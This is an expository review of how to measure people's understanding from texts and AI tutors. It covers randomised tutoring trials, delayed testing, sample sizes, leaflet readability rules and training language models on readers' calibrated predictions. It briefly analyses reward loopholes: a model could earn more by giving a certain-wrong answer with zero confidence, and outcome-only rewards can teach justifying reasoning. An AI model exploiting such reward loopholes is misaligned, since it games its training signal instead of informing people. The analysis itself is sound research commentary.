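Bransford and Schwartz argue that transfer seems rare partly because tests of it usually keep people away from books, colleagues and second attempts. They call this method "sequestered problem solving". Employers don't expect new staff to know everything on the first day, but do expect them to learn quickly. Bransford and Schwartz therefore propose testing *preparation for future learning*, or how well people learn something new with resources available.

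They illustrate the difference with a study in which fifth graders and college students had to plan how to save bald eagles from extinction. Neither group produced a workable plan. None of the college students realised, for instance, that baby eagles may imprint on the people who feed them. But when the researchers asked what they would want to find out first, the fifth graders tended to ask about individual eagles, such as how big they are and what they eat. The college students more often asked how the birds relate to their surroundings, such as what kind of ecosystem supports them.

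A test of the plans alone would have suggested that the extra years of school were useless for this problem. The students' questions suggest otherwise, but only indirectly, because Bransford and Schwartz presume that better questions would lead to better learning, and the study as they describe it did not check this. College students also differ from ten-year-olds in many ways besides having had more biology lessons.

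A more direct test would have people learn something new and then measure what they learned. Suppose a random half of the readers get heat pump text A, the other half get text B, and both groups do equally well on a quiz. Everyone then reads the same page about dehumidifiers, which use the same cycle to condense water out of damp air, and takes a quiz on it. If readers of text A average 15 out of 20 and those of text B average 11, text A prepared people better to learn about dehumidifiers, even though the first quiz showed no difference.

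Such a test takes longer, and its result depends on the second text. If the page on dehumidifiers is clear to everyone or to no one, both groups will score the same. But the test comes closer to measuring what many people want from an explanation. Someone who reads about heat pumps before meeting an installer mainly needs to follow what the installer says.

### The same readers a week later

Testers usually give their questions straight after the reading because it is convenient. This can lead them to prefer the wrong way of informing people. Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, had 180 students learn a short passage about the sun or sea otters in four periods. One group studied the passage in all four. Another studied it three times and then wrote down everything they could remember. A third studied it once and did the recall test three times, without any feedback.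 Half of each group took a final recall test five minutes later, and the other half after a week:

| | After 5 minutes | After a week |
|---|---|---|
| Studied four times | 83% | 40% |
| Studied three times, one test | 78% | 56% |
| Studied once, three tests | 71% | 61% |

Rereading looked like the best method after five minutes, but a week later it was clearly the worst. The students who only studied were the most confident that they would remember the passage in a week. They had read it about 14 times, compared with 3.4 times for those who took three tests.

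An earlier experiment with 120 students showed the same pattern. After five minutes, recall was higher with restudying than with a single test (81% to 75%), but it was lower after two days (54% to 68%) and after a week (42% to 56%). Both experiments measured how many of the passage's statements people could recall, so they show that testing helps people remember a text but don't show that it improves understanding. Situation models may fade more slowly than memory for these statements. Even so, a tester who wants to know which of two texts readers will retain better has no good reason to assume that an immediate test will show it. The advantage of teach-back in the Dutch emergency department fell by about half within days.

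A quiz taken right after reading affects the results of a second test a week later, so giving everyone both is not enough. They all get some of the benefit that Roediger and Karpicke found, and the tester can't tell how much they would have remembered without the quiz. The solution is to choose at random which readers take the test now and which take it later, as Roediger and Karpicke did. A tester with too few readers for that can at least use different questions each time. Some people also won't return for a delayed test, and those who do may be the ones who enjoyed the topic, so it is important to report how many came back from each group.

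### Taking the AI away

People can use an AI system to solve a new problem without understanding the problem, so a tester has to take the system away to find out what they have learned.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues did this in the experiment they report in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. Tech & Learning's *High School Math Students Used a GPT-4 AI Tutor. They Did Worse* gives the details. Nearly a thousand students in Turkey, in grades 9 to 11, took part during the 2023–24 school year. After a lesson, they practised problems with their notes and textbook. The researchers randomly assigned them to have no AI, a chatbot that worked like ordinary ChatGPT and would give them the answer ("GPT Base"), or one that used instructions written with teachers' input and gave hints instead ("GPT Tutor"). Then all the students took an exam without notes, textbook or AI. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication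 of the researchers' university, reports how the two AI groups did compared with the students who had no AI:

| | Practice, with AI | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% better | About the same |

These percentages are relative to the score of the students without AI. If those students had solved 30% of the practice problems, the GPT Base group would have solved 44% and the GPT Tutor group 68%.

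The practice results alone were misleading. Both chatbots raised practice scores, but on the exam, students who had used GPT Base did worse than those who had used a textbook, and students who had used the other chatbot did no better, even though it had more than doubled their practice scores. The researchers think that students used GPT Base as a crutch. The other chatbot's hints avoided most of the harm, but the exam provides no evidence that they taught anything extra. Because the exam directly followed the practice session, it also can't show whether the differences lasted. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026), a later mathematics experiment by Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, AI help again improved accuracy during practice, but the most encouraging gains on a delayed test were only marginally significant and mostly limited to material the students had practised.

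Adults learning at work face the same problem. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Choosing an unfamiliar library largely replaced a pre-test, since nobody could already know how to use it. Shen and Tamkin gave the programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks and told them to work as fast as they could. Half had a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the complete code for both tasks.

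Afterwards, everyone took a 27-point quiz without AI on finding errors, reading code and explaining concepts, skills a person needs to check code written by an AI. The group that had used AI scored 4.15 points lower (an effect of 0.74 standard deviations, p = 0.01). Anthropic, where the research took place, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without. The largest difference was on questions about finding errors, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. Working without AI did not take significantly longer (p = 0.39), although four people in that group did not finish the second task.

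Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code and asked for explanations afterwards | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
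| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. The programmers chose how to use the assistant, so these scores don't show that AI does no harm to people who ask it to explain things. Those who were most eager to learn may have asked for explanations and would have done well on the quiz anyway. To test this, a researcher would have to assign people at random to an assistant that explains or one that only writes code.

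In the trial runs, it was hard to keep people from using AI. In the first, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin had to switch to another recruitment platform, where they could record participants' screens. The recordings showed people scrolling between quiz questions to find clues to the answers, so the researchers split the quiz over several pages. An online test that only asks people not to use AI will underestimate the difference between the groups if people in the comparison group use it while learning. If people use AI on the quiz, their scores will reflect the AI's ability instead of their own understanding.

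Bransford and Schwartz's complaint about sequestered tests applies here too, since few programmers will have to work without AI. But the researchers would have learned little from a quiz that allowed AI, because an assistant that can do the whole task gives everyone much the same score. One compromise would be to give each person the instructions for a part of Trio that neither group had seen, but no chatbot, and measure how long they take to get it working.

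## How can people's understanding be used to evaluate an AI system?

A heating company is thinking of replacing its 600-word heat pump text with a chatbot. To find out whether customers would understand more, it could do the following:

1. Two engineers list what a customer needs to know and write questions about it, without seeing the text or any of the chatbot's answers.
2. People who have read nothing about heat pumps try the questions, and the engineers replace any that most of them get right.
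3. The company assigns customers at random to the text or the chatbot and gives both groups the same time to learn.
4. A random half of each group takes the test straight afterwards and the other half a week later, all without the text, the chatbot or a search engine.
5. The company compares everyone assigned to the chatbot with everyone assigned to the text, including people who barely used either.

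If the engineers wrote their questions from the chatbot's answers, the questions would cover only what the chatbot had mentioned, which would make the text look worse than it is. Questions based on the text would have the opposite bias.

Researchers call the last step an *intention-to-treat* comparison. If the company left out customers who gave up on the chatbot after one question, it would be comparing only the more patient chatbot users with all the text readers. Including everyone shows the effect of offering the chatbot, and the company has to decide whether to offer it.

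These steps don't include a pre-test, since random assignment makes one optional. But a pre-test would let the company compare the groups more precisely and see whether the chatbot helps beginners more than experts. The company could use pre-test questions about heating in general to avoid giving away what is on the final test.

The company could also add a third group that gets no teaching, to check whether the chatbot teaches anything. *StudentBench* (2026) reports a trial of this kind, in which students preparing for the GRE, an American admission test for graduate school, had an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. The AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains.

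### How many people does it take?

An effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation. If scores on a 20-question test have a standard deviation of 4 points, a difference of 0.8 points is an effect size of 0.2.

With *n* people in each group, the standard error of the difference, in standard deviations, is √(2/*n*). Researchers usually want an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real, which requires an effect of about 2.8 standard errors. Setting *d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives

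people in each group ≈ 16 / d²

| Effect to detect | People in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 |
| 0.3 | 178 |
| 0.2 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. This makes it hard to compare two good explanations, because the difference between them will probably be small. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) assigned 334 university students to a textbook or one of two versions of an AI tutor. With about 111 students per group, the smallest effect they could reliably detect is 0.38, according to the formula.

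A pre-test multiplies the number of people needed by 1 − *r*², where *r* is its correlation with the post-test. If *r* is 0.7, the evaluator needs 204 people instead of 400. A delayed test increases the number. An evaluator who tests half the readers immediately and the rest a week later needs 400 people in each of four groups to detect an effect of 0.2 at both times, and 800 in each to detect a change of 0.2 in the effect between those times.

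Schools often have to assign whole classes, and pupils in the same class share a teacher, so 25 of them provide less information than 25 unconnected people. The evaluator should multiply the sample by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of pupils in a class and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With 25 pupils and ρ = 0.1 the multiplier is 3.4, so detecting an effect of 0.2 takes about 1,360 pupils, or 54 classes, in each group.

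### What does each measure cost?

*RELAY* (Chan, Han et al., 2026) paid readers of medical summaries $8 an hour. The rough costs below are for testing 800 people at that rate. The times are guesses, and the marking costs assume that two raters, paid $30 an hour, each spend two minutes on each person's answers.

| Measure | Time per reader | Pay for 800 readers | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One self-rating | 10 seconds | $18 | None |
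| Ten multiple-choice questions | 5 minutes | $530 | None |
| Ten probabilities | 6 minutes | $640 | None |
| One written explanation | 6 minutes | $640 | $1,600 |
| Two transfer problems | 8 minutes | $850 | $1,600 |
| A hundred answers with confidence ratings | 50 minutes | $5,300 | None |

Fifteen minutes of learning would add $1,600 to the cost of any of the measures. Multiple-choice questions also need a few days of expert work and a trial run, but this work is the same for 80 readers as for 8,000. A company that can afford to build a chatbot can therefore afford to run any of these tests once, but not for every small change to the system, so some researchers use simulated readers.

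A delayed test costs little extra in participant pay, but some people drop out before taking it. In the study by Chan and colleagues, 83 people completed the first stage and 50 completed the third, with a median of three days between sessions. At that rate, an evaluator would need to start with more than 1,300 people to finish with 800.

### The tests that medicine leaflets have to pass

Regulators already require evidence that readers understand some texts. In the European Union, a company that sells a medicine must consult patients about the leaflet in the box. The European Commission's *Guideline on the Readability of the Labelling and Package Leaflet of Medicinal Products for Human Use* (2009) describes one way to do this. After a small pilot, an interviewer tests the leaflet on ten people, the company fixes any problems, and the interviewer tests it on ten more. The test has about 12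 to 15 questions on the points that matter most for safe use. People keep the leaflet while they answer, and they have to find the information and then show that they understand it.

The leaflet passes if 90% of people can find the information and 90% of those can show that they understand it. Together that is 81% of people, so the guideline requires 16 out of 20 to do both. The leaflet must meet this threshold on every question, so an excellent result on the dose can't make up for a poor one on side effects.

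Testing a leaflet on 20 people is enough to reveal a badly worded paragraph, but the sample is too small to make the pass mark precise. If only 70% of the public could find and understand some point, a group of 20 randomly chosen people would still reach the pass mark of 16 about 24% of the time. A good leaflet can also fail. If 90% of the public would succeed on each of 15 questions, and the results for each question were independent, the leaflet would fall below the pass mark on at least one question about half the time.

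Under the US Food and Drug Administration's 2010 guidance, *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products*, the company chooses a target comprehension score for each message in advance, and sets it higher where a misunderstanding could do more harm. The agency also wants the study to include people with limited literacy. Many of the questions describe an imaginary person, such as a man with a headache who already takes a blood thinner, and ask whether he may use the product.

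Passing a comprehension study may not predict what people will do at home. In *Literacy and Misunderstanding Prescription Drug Labels* (2006), Davis, Wolf and colleagues showed labels to 395 patients. Of those with low literacy, 71% could correctly state the instruction "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily", but only 35% could show how many tablets to take in a day. Even people who can apply a label may ignore it. In 2005 and 2007, the agency's advisers voted against selling the cholesterol drug lovastatin without a prescription, largely because many people in the manufacturer's trials chose to take it even though the label ruled them out. The agency may therefore ask for a trial of actual use as well as a comprehension study.

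An AI company could adopt a pass mark for each message, because comparing two chatbots shows only which is better. Both may still leave half their users unaware of a dangerous drug interaction.

### Personalised summaries of medical research

Chan and colleagues tested whether people understand medical research better when a language model adapts it to them. Fifty Americans without medical training read three summaries that experts had written for the public. For three other pieces of research, they each asked a chatbot based on GPT-5.2 at least three questions, and it then wrote them a personalized summary. After each summary, they answered questions in which they had to select every correct option.

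The average comprehension score was 9.03 with the experts' summaries and 9.83 with the personalised ones, a difference of 0.80 points (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.39). One figure caption reports this difference in points as "d = 0.80", which could be mistaken for a very large standardised effect. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation of people's individual score differences gives a standardised effect of about 0.38. Twenty-seven people did better with the personalised summaries and 13 did worse.

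The questions were fair to the experts, because GPT-4o drafted them and medical annotators selected them before any personalised summary existed, and each had to be answerable from the summary alone. The order of the tasks is a weakness. Everyone read the experts' summaries first, because Chan and colleagues feared that practice with the chatbot would help people with later summaries. This order means that later scores may have been higher because people had got better at this kind of test. However, scores didn't climb steadily, and they jumped by 0.70 points when people started using the chatbot, which counts against that explanation. Randomising the order would have been more convincing.

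It is also unclear what helped because, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, the two kinds of summary differed in length and style as well as in personalisation, and only one came with a conversation. Asking three questions about a study also made people spend time thinking about it, which may itself have improved their understanding.

People rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine aspects of quality, but the ratings had almost no correlation with comprehension (0.08 at most). In this study, asking people which summary was better would have led to the right choice on average without showing who had understood it.

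A comprehension test also misses false statements that no question covers. In a separate comparison without readers, Chan and colleagues checked the explanations that models had added to the research against passages from medical papers. The passages supported 64% of GPT-5.2's added claims in ordinary summaries and 51% when the model had a profile of the reader. The check used only five passages, so an unsupported claim could be true. Even so, an evaluator should check the AI's output for errors and test its readers.

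### OpenAI's study mode

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a trial of study mode, a ChatGPT setting that guides students through a problem and checks their understanding. More than 300 college students prepared for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics, in sessions of about 40 minutes. One of three groups used Google Search, YouTube and similar sources, with AI summaries switched off. The other two used different versions of study mode.

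In microeconomics, students with study mode scored roughly 15% higher in relative terms, like a rise from 60 to 69 out of 100. In neuroscience their scores were slightly higher, but the difference could easily have been due to chance, and technical problems had cut into their study time. With about 200 students using study mode and 100 not, the trial was also too small to reliably detect effects below about 0.34 standard deviations, or somewhat less after adjustment for the quizzes students took beforehand. Since no group used ordinary ChatGPT, the trial can't show how much the study mode setting itself contributed.

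OpenAI concluded that one exam says too little about how people learn with AI over time. With the University of Tartu and a Stanford research group, it has built the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, which combines several kinds of evidence:

- Classifiers find "learning moments" in users' conversations, such as the correction of an error.
- Automated graders judge whether the learner reached their goal and whether the AI taught well.
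- Other graders follow the same learner over months, looking for changes such as greater persistence.
- Learners take established tests of memory, creativity and critical thinking inside ChatGPT.
- Schools can add exam scores and classroom observations.

A study with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18 is meant to validate the suite. Following people for months is an improvement on testing them once. But the first three kinds of evidence come from conversations with the AI, where a student can sound competent by repeating words from the AI's last message. The graders would be useful if their scores predicted how well the same students later did in an exam without AI. OpenAI also intends to use the results to improve its models, and a measure that worked for evaluation may stop working once it is used this way.

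### Three trials of AI tutors

Trials in schools and universities last longer and use outcomes that matter to students. Three from 2026 appear to contradict one another.

In Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), teachers in Sierra Leone used Gemini in half their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Pupils worked in pairs on a shared device, using a version of Gemini that mostly asked guiding questions. Teachers prepared the tasks and led a class discussion afterwards.

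*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee over two years. Pupils who were behind in mathematics practised on Khan Academy, a learning website, during their daily remedial sessions. The site's AI tutor, Khanmigo, gave hints when pupils asked.

In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied an assistant that the University of Maryland had built on GPT-4o. It drew on each course's materials, and students could choose whether to use it.

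| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 aged 13 or older | Pupils in remedial mathematics, grades 6–8 | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Randomly assigned | 48 classrooms | 53 grades within schools | 30 instructors |
| Comparison group | Ordinary lessons | Remedial lessons, often with other software | The same or similar courses without the assistant |
| Use of the AI | 69% of pupils had at least 12 hours | The median pupil wrote to the tutor on a third of practice days | About 15% of students ever used it |
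| Outcome | Mathematics test by an outside firm | The district's usual mathematics test | Final course grade |
| Effect in standard deviations | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 per school year | −0.37 |

The first two results conflict less than they seem to. The 95% confidence interval for Sierra Leone runs from 0.03 to 0.49, which includes the Tennessee estimates. The interval is wide because Google and Fab AI assigned whole classrooms rather than individual pupils. Although 1,423 pupils took both tests, the result is only about as precise as one from a study that individually assigned 150 pupils to each group. The gain also came entirely from grade 8, where it was about 0.35, while grade 7 pupils with Gemini did slightly worse than those without it (−0.08).

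Google and Fab AI equate the eight-week gain to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of extra learning. That figure is so large partly because the conversion assumes that pupils in poorer countries typically gain only about 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations a year. In this trial, pupils in ordinary lessons hardly improved between the two tests (0.007), and a new way of teaching has more room to help where pupils are learning so little. In Tennessee, by contrast, 14 of the 18 schools used other practice software in at least some of the comparison sessions, so the trial there measured what Khan Academy and its tutor added beyond such software.

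### How much does use explain?

The effects in the table are larger where students used the AI more. In Tennessee, nearly all students tried Khanmigo, but the median student wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the others were bare answers, clicks on suggested prompts or replies like "idk". Oreopoulos and Low note that the gains resemble those from Khan Academy without AI, and conclude that students probably learned from the extra practice.

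Google and Fab AI's figures don't establish their claim that pupils benefited more the more they used Gemini. They report a gain of 0.38 for pupils who reached 12 hours, but this comes from scaling up the effect of being assigned to Gemini. Dividing that effect, 0.258, by the 69% of pupils who reached 12 hours already gives 0.37. The calculation assumes that pupils who fell short of 12 hours gained nothing, so it can't show that they gained less.

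For Maryland, if about 15% of students used the assistant and it lowered the average grade by 0.37 standard deviations, the same calculation implies that users' grades fell by about 2.5 standard deviations on average. That drop would take a typical student to the bottom 1% of the class, yet about 40% of users had only one session. Bartanen (2026) argues in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that an effect this large from so little use isn't credible.

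The assistant may also have changed courses for students who never opened it, for instance because their instructors taught differently. Or the two groups of instructors may have differed by chance. Suppose that instructors' average grades vary by 0.4 standard deviations, because some mark more strictly or have stronger students. With 15 instructors in each group, the groups would typically differ by about 0.15 standard deviations even without an assistant. Liu and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing instructors of the same or similar courses, but their estimate for all courses, −0.29, was not statistically significant at the usual level.

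The Maryland result is harder to interpret because it is based on course grades. In Sierra Leone, an outside firm wrote the test and scored it without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. In Tennessee, every pupil took the test anyway. A course grade depends on the instructor, who knew whether the class had the assistant, and it can fall because students hand in less work. Recorded participation in online activities, including quizzes and assignments, fell by 0.90 standard deviations. The grades may therefore reflect less work, less understanding, or a difference in how instructors ran the course.

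The assistant's design may also matter. It gave direct answers by default, and at the end of the term only two instructors were using the mode that guides students towards an answer. AI tools can improve learning at universities. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors built AI tools for difficulties in their own classes, and learning rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the class level. Palmer (2026) reports in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that Maryland is still holding off on a wider release.

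Low use is therefore a good explanation for the small effect in Tennessee, but not for the negative effect in Maryland. Greater use may not be enough to raise achievement either. In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) tested an AI literacy platform in elementary schools with and without a human tutor in the room. Pupils used the platform more when a tutor was present, but Oreopoulos and Low report that their achievement didn't rise.

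The three trials also don't show how long the learning lasts after people stop using the AI. In Sierra Leone, the researchers finished collecting data five days after the last lesson, according to the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of trials. The trials also can't separate the effect of the AI from the effects of what came with it, such as work in pairs or extra practice. Separating them requires giving both groups the same lessons and software, with the AI switched off for one group. Oreopoulos and colleagues did this in their later experiment with more than 6,000 pupils in the same Tennessee district, so its modest results on the delayed test are better evidence about AI tutoring itself than the larger gain in Sierra Leone.

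## Can readers' predictions be used as a training reward?

Suppose someone asks an AI system about heat pumps, reads its answer and then states how likely it is that one would work at −5 °C. A proper scoring rule scores that probability according to whether the pump would in fact work, and it gives people their best expected score when they state what they believe. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposed using the reader's score as the reward for the model that wrote the answer.

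They wanted to stop language models from confidently stating falsehoods. They call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated predictions about related questions.

### How the training works

Each round starts with a trivia question and its answer. A language model turns the question into a request, for example for a paragraph on the famous novel whose young hero hides in an apple barrel at sea. The model in training writes the paragraph. A reader then sees the question and the paragraph, and gives a probability to each possible answer. The model's reward is the logarithmic score:

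reward = log(probability the reader gave to the right answer)

With natural logarithms, a paragraph gets a reward of −0.29 if it leaves the reader 75% sure of the right answer, *Treasure Island*, and −1.90 if it leaves them only 15% sure. The highest possible reward is zero, when the reader is certain of the right answer.

Training required hundreds of thousands of such predictions, so Band and colleagues used a stand-in for the reader. They first had Claude 2 make predictions from paragraphs alone, without using what it already knew. They then trained two smaller models to imitate Claude on 20,000 questions. One lists the answers that a paragraph suggests, and the other gives each answer a probability. Because the second model scores each answer separately, its probabilities can add up to more than 100%, so the reward includes a penalty for totals other than 100%. Another penalty keeps the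 writing of the model being trained close to what it produced before this training, which makes it harder for that model to exploit the stand-in's mistakes.

The model was Llama 2 7B, which is small and now old. It had to learn to express doubt before it could learn from the reward, so training had two stages. In the first, the model wrote eight paragraphs for each of 10,000 requests, and Claude combined each set into one paragraph that stated each claim with a confidence based on how many of the eight made it. Llama then learned to write like these summaries. The second stage was reinforcement learning with the reward above, on 40,000 other questions. Afterwards, the model's paragraph about the boy in the barrel gave *Treasure Island* a 75% chance and *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15%.

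### Did readers become better calibrated?

The main baseline was the same Llama model with a simpler reward, which it earned whenever its paragraph contained the right answer. People judged paragraphs from each model on about 1,000 questions:

| Training | Reader's top answer was right | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| First stage only | 57.4% | 0.163 |
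| Both stages | 60.1% | 0.116 |

(The gap is the average difference between confidence and the share of right answers, without squaring.)

The fall from 0.404 to 0.116 is less impressive than it looks, because in real life many people would have doubted some of what the baseline model wrote. That model stated everything as fact, and the readers were told to take the paragraphs literally and ignore their own knowledge. They were therefore almost 100% confident every time, so the baseline's 0.404 is simply the share of answers that were wrong.

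Comparing results after the first stage with results after both stages is a better test of the reward. The gap fell from 0.163 to 0.116, although the confidence intervals overlap slightly. With Claude as the reader and more than 11,000 questions, it fell from 0.166 to 0.108, so the improvement is probably real. The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On biomedical questions, the gap fell from 0.389 to 0.342.

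Unlike ordinary readers, the human readers in the experiment saw the right answer next to each paragraph. They reported how confident the paragraph would make them in its top answer, and whether that answer was right. Of 117 people who took a screening test, 15 did the main task, and Band and colleagues later dropped five whose judgements had stopped agreeing with Claude's. The experiment is good evidence that careful people and Claude interpret "75%" in much the same way, but weak evidence about what ordinary readers would come to believe.

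### Rewarding a listener's acceptance

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, also trained models on how their answers affect a listener, but their listener only accepts or rejects each answer. One language model answered trivia questions, ten times each, and another played the listener. The researchers blanked out the answer itself, so that the listener had to go by how confident the rest sounded. They then ranked the results:

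1. The listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.
2. The listener rejects a right answer.
3. The listener accepts a wrong answer.

Training made the higher-ranked responses more likely. In a small test, five people judged 79 answers from the original model and 78 from the trained one, excluding questions they could answer themselves. They accepted 32 wrong answers from the original model and 17 from the trained one. The number of right answers they accepted barely changed, from 31 with the original model to 30 with the trained one.

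This ranking treats a wrong answer that the listener rejects as equal to a right answer that the listener accepts. The model can therefore do well by expressing uncertainty, and the share of questions it declined to answer rose from under 1% to 25%. The score that Band and colleagues used also rewards information, because the model gets a higher reward for leaving a reader 95% sure of the right answer than for leaving them at 50%.

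Training on the listener's reactions also changed the model's tone. It hedged more when it was wrong, and added details or sounded more authoritative when it was right. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, it answered "December" with 100% confidence and explained, "Pearl Harbor. Duh." An authoritative tone helps readers only while it goes with right answers, and a reader who learns to trust it may be misled by another chatbot that always sounds authoritative.

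### Learning from real people's decisions

Much of the later work with scoring rules does not involve readers. In a 2025 method by Damani and colleagues, described in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), a model states its confidence in its own answer, and a scoring rule scores that confidence. The method in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) rewrites a model's hedging to match a separate estimate of the model's confidence, and does not reward anyone's prediction either.

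*Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) uses a second model, the listener, to read the first model's reasoning about which image people prefer. Part of the reward is the listener's probability for the right image minus 0.5, or zero if that is negative. This isn't a proper scoring rule, because a model that is 70% sure of its choice maximizes its expected value for this part of the reward by making the listener completely certain.

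The closest successor is *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Over four months, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions about whether a person or an AI had written a short text, with hints about what to look for. The researchers used these decisions to train a simulator that predicts how likely people are to decide correctly after reading a given text and hints. The logarithm of that probability became the reward for the model that writes the hints.

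In a new randomised experiment, people given hints produced by this training were right 63.8% of the time, 8 to 13 percentage points more than with the alternatives. These included training on human preferences, on the model's own accuracy, and on a language model's guesses at the volunteers' decisions. The real decisions led to better results than the guesses, so collecting them seems to have helped. The original hints tended to point to signs of human authorship regardless of who had written the text, and the training reduced this bias. But the reward is based on people's choices, not on probabilities they state. People could also see the hints when they made their choices, so they may have done better by following better hints, without getting better at spotting AI writing themselves.

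### Five rules with the same ideal answer

Every strictly proper scoring rule gives the best expected score for the true probability, so it might seem not to matter which one a developer uses. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested this by training the same model with five different rules. They scored the model's own forecasts of news events, not a reader's. These are the results on 965 new questions:

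| Reward | Brier score | Gap between confidence and accuracy | ROC area | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| No training | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

The spherical rule divides p, the probability given to the actual outcome, by √(p² + (1 − p)²). The Beta(2,8) rule gives extra weight to decisions that depend on small probabilities, and the Beta(8,8) rule gives extra weight to decisions that depend on whether something is more likely than not.

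Some of these differences are due to chance, since most of the rules had only one training run. When Turtel and colleagues trained three models with the logarithmic rule and three with the Brier rule, the average Brier scores were nearly equal (0.165 and 0.166), but their errors differed in kind. The Brier-trained models made more use of relevant information, while the logarithmic-trained models had less systematic bias and less random variation.

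The rules can have different effects because training never reaches the ideal. Training samples several forecasts for the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so the size of each difference in score matters. If the event happens, a forecast of 10% beats one of 1% by 2.30 under the logarithmic rule, while 59% beats 50% by 0.17, so the first difference is about 14 times as large as the second. Under the Brier rule, the differences are 0.17 and 0.08, so the first is only about twice as large.

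If readers make the forecasts, one careless answer can greatly change the reward under the logarithmic rule. Band and colleagues counted probabilities below 0.01% as 0.01%. With that limit, a reader who types 0 instead of 100 for a true statement lowers the model's reward by about as much as moving 16 readers from 50% to 90% raises it. Under the Brier rule, the same slip cancels the gain from only about four readers. This makes the Brier rule safer with real people, unless small probabilities matter to the topic, as with the risks of an operation.

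A bounded rule is also safer to combine with other rewards. Damani and colleagues give one point for a right answer and subtract the Brier loss of the stated confidence. A model that has a 30% chance of being right and states 30% confidence earns an average of 0.3 − 0.21 = 0.09 points. With the logarithmic loss it would average 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31, so it would score higher by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, which earns zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this loophole as the reason for choosing the Brier score.

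### Could real readers supply the reward?

The second stage of training by Band and colleagues used 768,000 paragraphs, in 1,500 updates of 512 paragraphs each. They paid people $0.85 per judgement, so having one person judge each paragraph would have cost about $650,000, which a large AI company could afford. Volunteers would be too slow, taking 12 years at the rate at which Shu and colleagues collected decisions.

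One reader's probability is a noisy measure of a text. Suppose that text A would leave readers 75% sure of a true statement on average and text B 65%, with a standard deviation of 25 points between readers. If responses are roughly normally distributed, the better text comes out ahead this often:

| Readers per text | A scores higher |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 71% |
| 16 | 87% |
| 100 | 99.8% |

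An evaluator choosing between A and B would want about 100 readers for each. Training can use one reader per text, because random errors cancel out over many updates. For a fixed number of readers, having each read a different text is usually better than having several read the same one. An update with 512 texts would then need 512 readers and cost about $435.

Adding readers doesn't reduce the noise from luck in the outcome. If an event with a 70% chance doesn't happen, training reinforces the texts that made readers doubt it most, however many people read them. Only averaging over more events can reduce this noise. Xu et al. (2026) add in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that rewarding a forecast for a single outcome can teach a model to reason in ways that merely justify that outcome.

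Questions about the future also take time to resolve. Turtel and colleagues used questions about events 7 to 90 days ahead, and 1,500 training updates would take about 29 years if each required a week's wait. They avoided the wait by using past events and giving the model only news from before each forecast. This doesn't work for human readers, who can't forget news they have already seen. Trivia and textbook questions already have answers, but they only work with readers who don't know those answers.

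A stand-in could solve much of this problem. It has to predict readers' forecasts rather than the events themselves, so it can be trained on people's forecasts before the events resolve. A developer could then use it to score texts about past events. The stand-in must imitate people's ignorance as well as their reading, which language models do badly without special preparation. In *KnowledgeGain* (2026), a model that simply answered the questions was far too accurate and never answered "don't know".

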